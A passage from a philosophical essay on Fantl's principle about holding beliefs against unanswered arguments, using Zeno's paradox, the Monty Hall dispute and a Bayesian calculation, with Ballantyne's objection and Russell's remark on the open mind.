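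We believe in motion because we see things move, and seeing them move does not depend on any view about infinity. That belief is also much more certain than Zeno's premise that nobody can complete infinitely many tasks. The belief that the doors were equally likely came from a quick judgement about probability, and vos Savant's argument challenged that judgement. Her critics had no separate evidence, so by Fantl's test they were not entitled to keep their belief without answering her argument.

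Many of the critics were also competent to judge a three-sentence argument, and an expert who checks something so short and finds no mistake has strong evidence that it is correct. But most of them thought vos Savant had made a mistake by forgetting that only two doors were left. Fantl warns that people tend to see mistakes in sound arguments whose conclusions they reject. Mistakenly believing that you have answered an argument can mislead you as much as failing to answer it, and a rule about unanswered arguments does not prevent this error.

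Unlike Zeno's premise, the Monty Hall dispute could be settled by a simple experiment. Two people with three playing cards can play a hundred rounds in an evening. If switching wins 67 of them, about as many as vos Savant's answer predicts, that result is about 360 times as likely if she is right as it would be if switching won half the time. Even a critic who began 99% sure that she was wrong should then think it 79% likely that she was right.

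### Whether the policy protects false beliefs

Fantl's principle applies only to people who know that they are right. Nobody can know something false, so strictly speaking the principle never protects a false belief. But people who are wrong often think that they know, and the principle does not help them tell the difference. Ballantyne raised this objection, and Fantl replied by comparing his principle to the rule that you may serve a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true, although a cook who is wrong about the ingredients may kill somebody by trying to follow it.

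The comparison is fair, but the cook can read the label, while a person with a controversial belief usually has nothing comparable to consult. Suppose 100 people are each 98% sure of their views on some technical subject, but only 70 of them are right. All 100 then meet arguments they have no skill in judging. If each lowers their confidence to 97.8%, as the layperson did, the 30 who are wrong keep their beliefs along with the 70 who are right. The group's 98% confidence was unjustified from the start, and its members could not have learned this from the arguments.

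The policy does not make these 30 people worse off, since arguments they cannot judge would be as likely to mislead the other 70 as to correct the 30. They can discover their mistakes only through evidence they can judge, such as a hundred rounds with playing cards, an eclipse that arrives on the wrong day, or the news that most specialists disagree with them. A believer who also explains away such evidence is doing much more than keeping a belief against an argument too difficult to assess.

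Fantl places Russell's remark about the "theoretical limitations of the open mind" at the front of his book. Russell thought these limitations were real, but that it was almost always wise to recommend an open mind because people have too little of it. A person who cannot fault an argument can act on both points. They may keep their belief and still give the argument to someone who might be able to fault it, provided they decide beforehand to take that person's verdict seriously.
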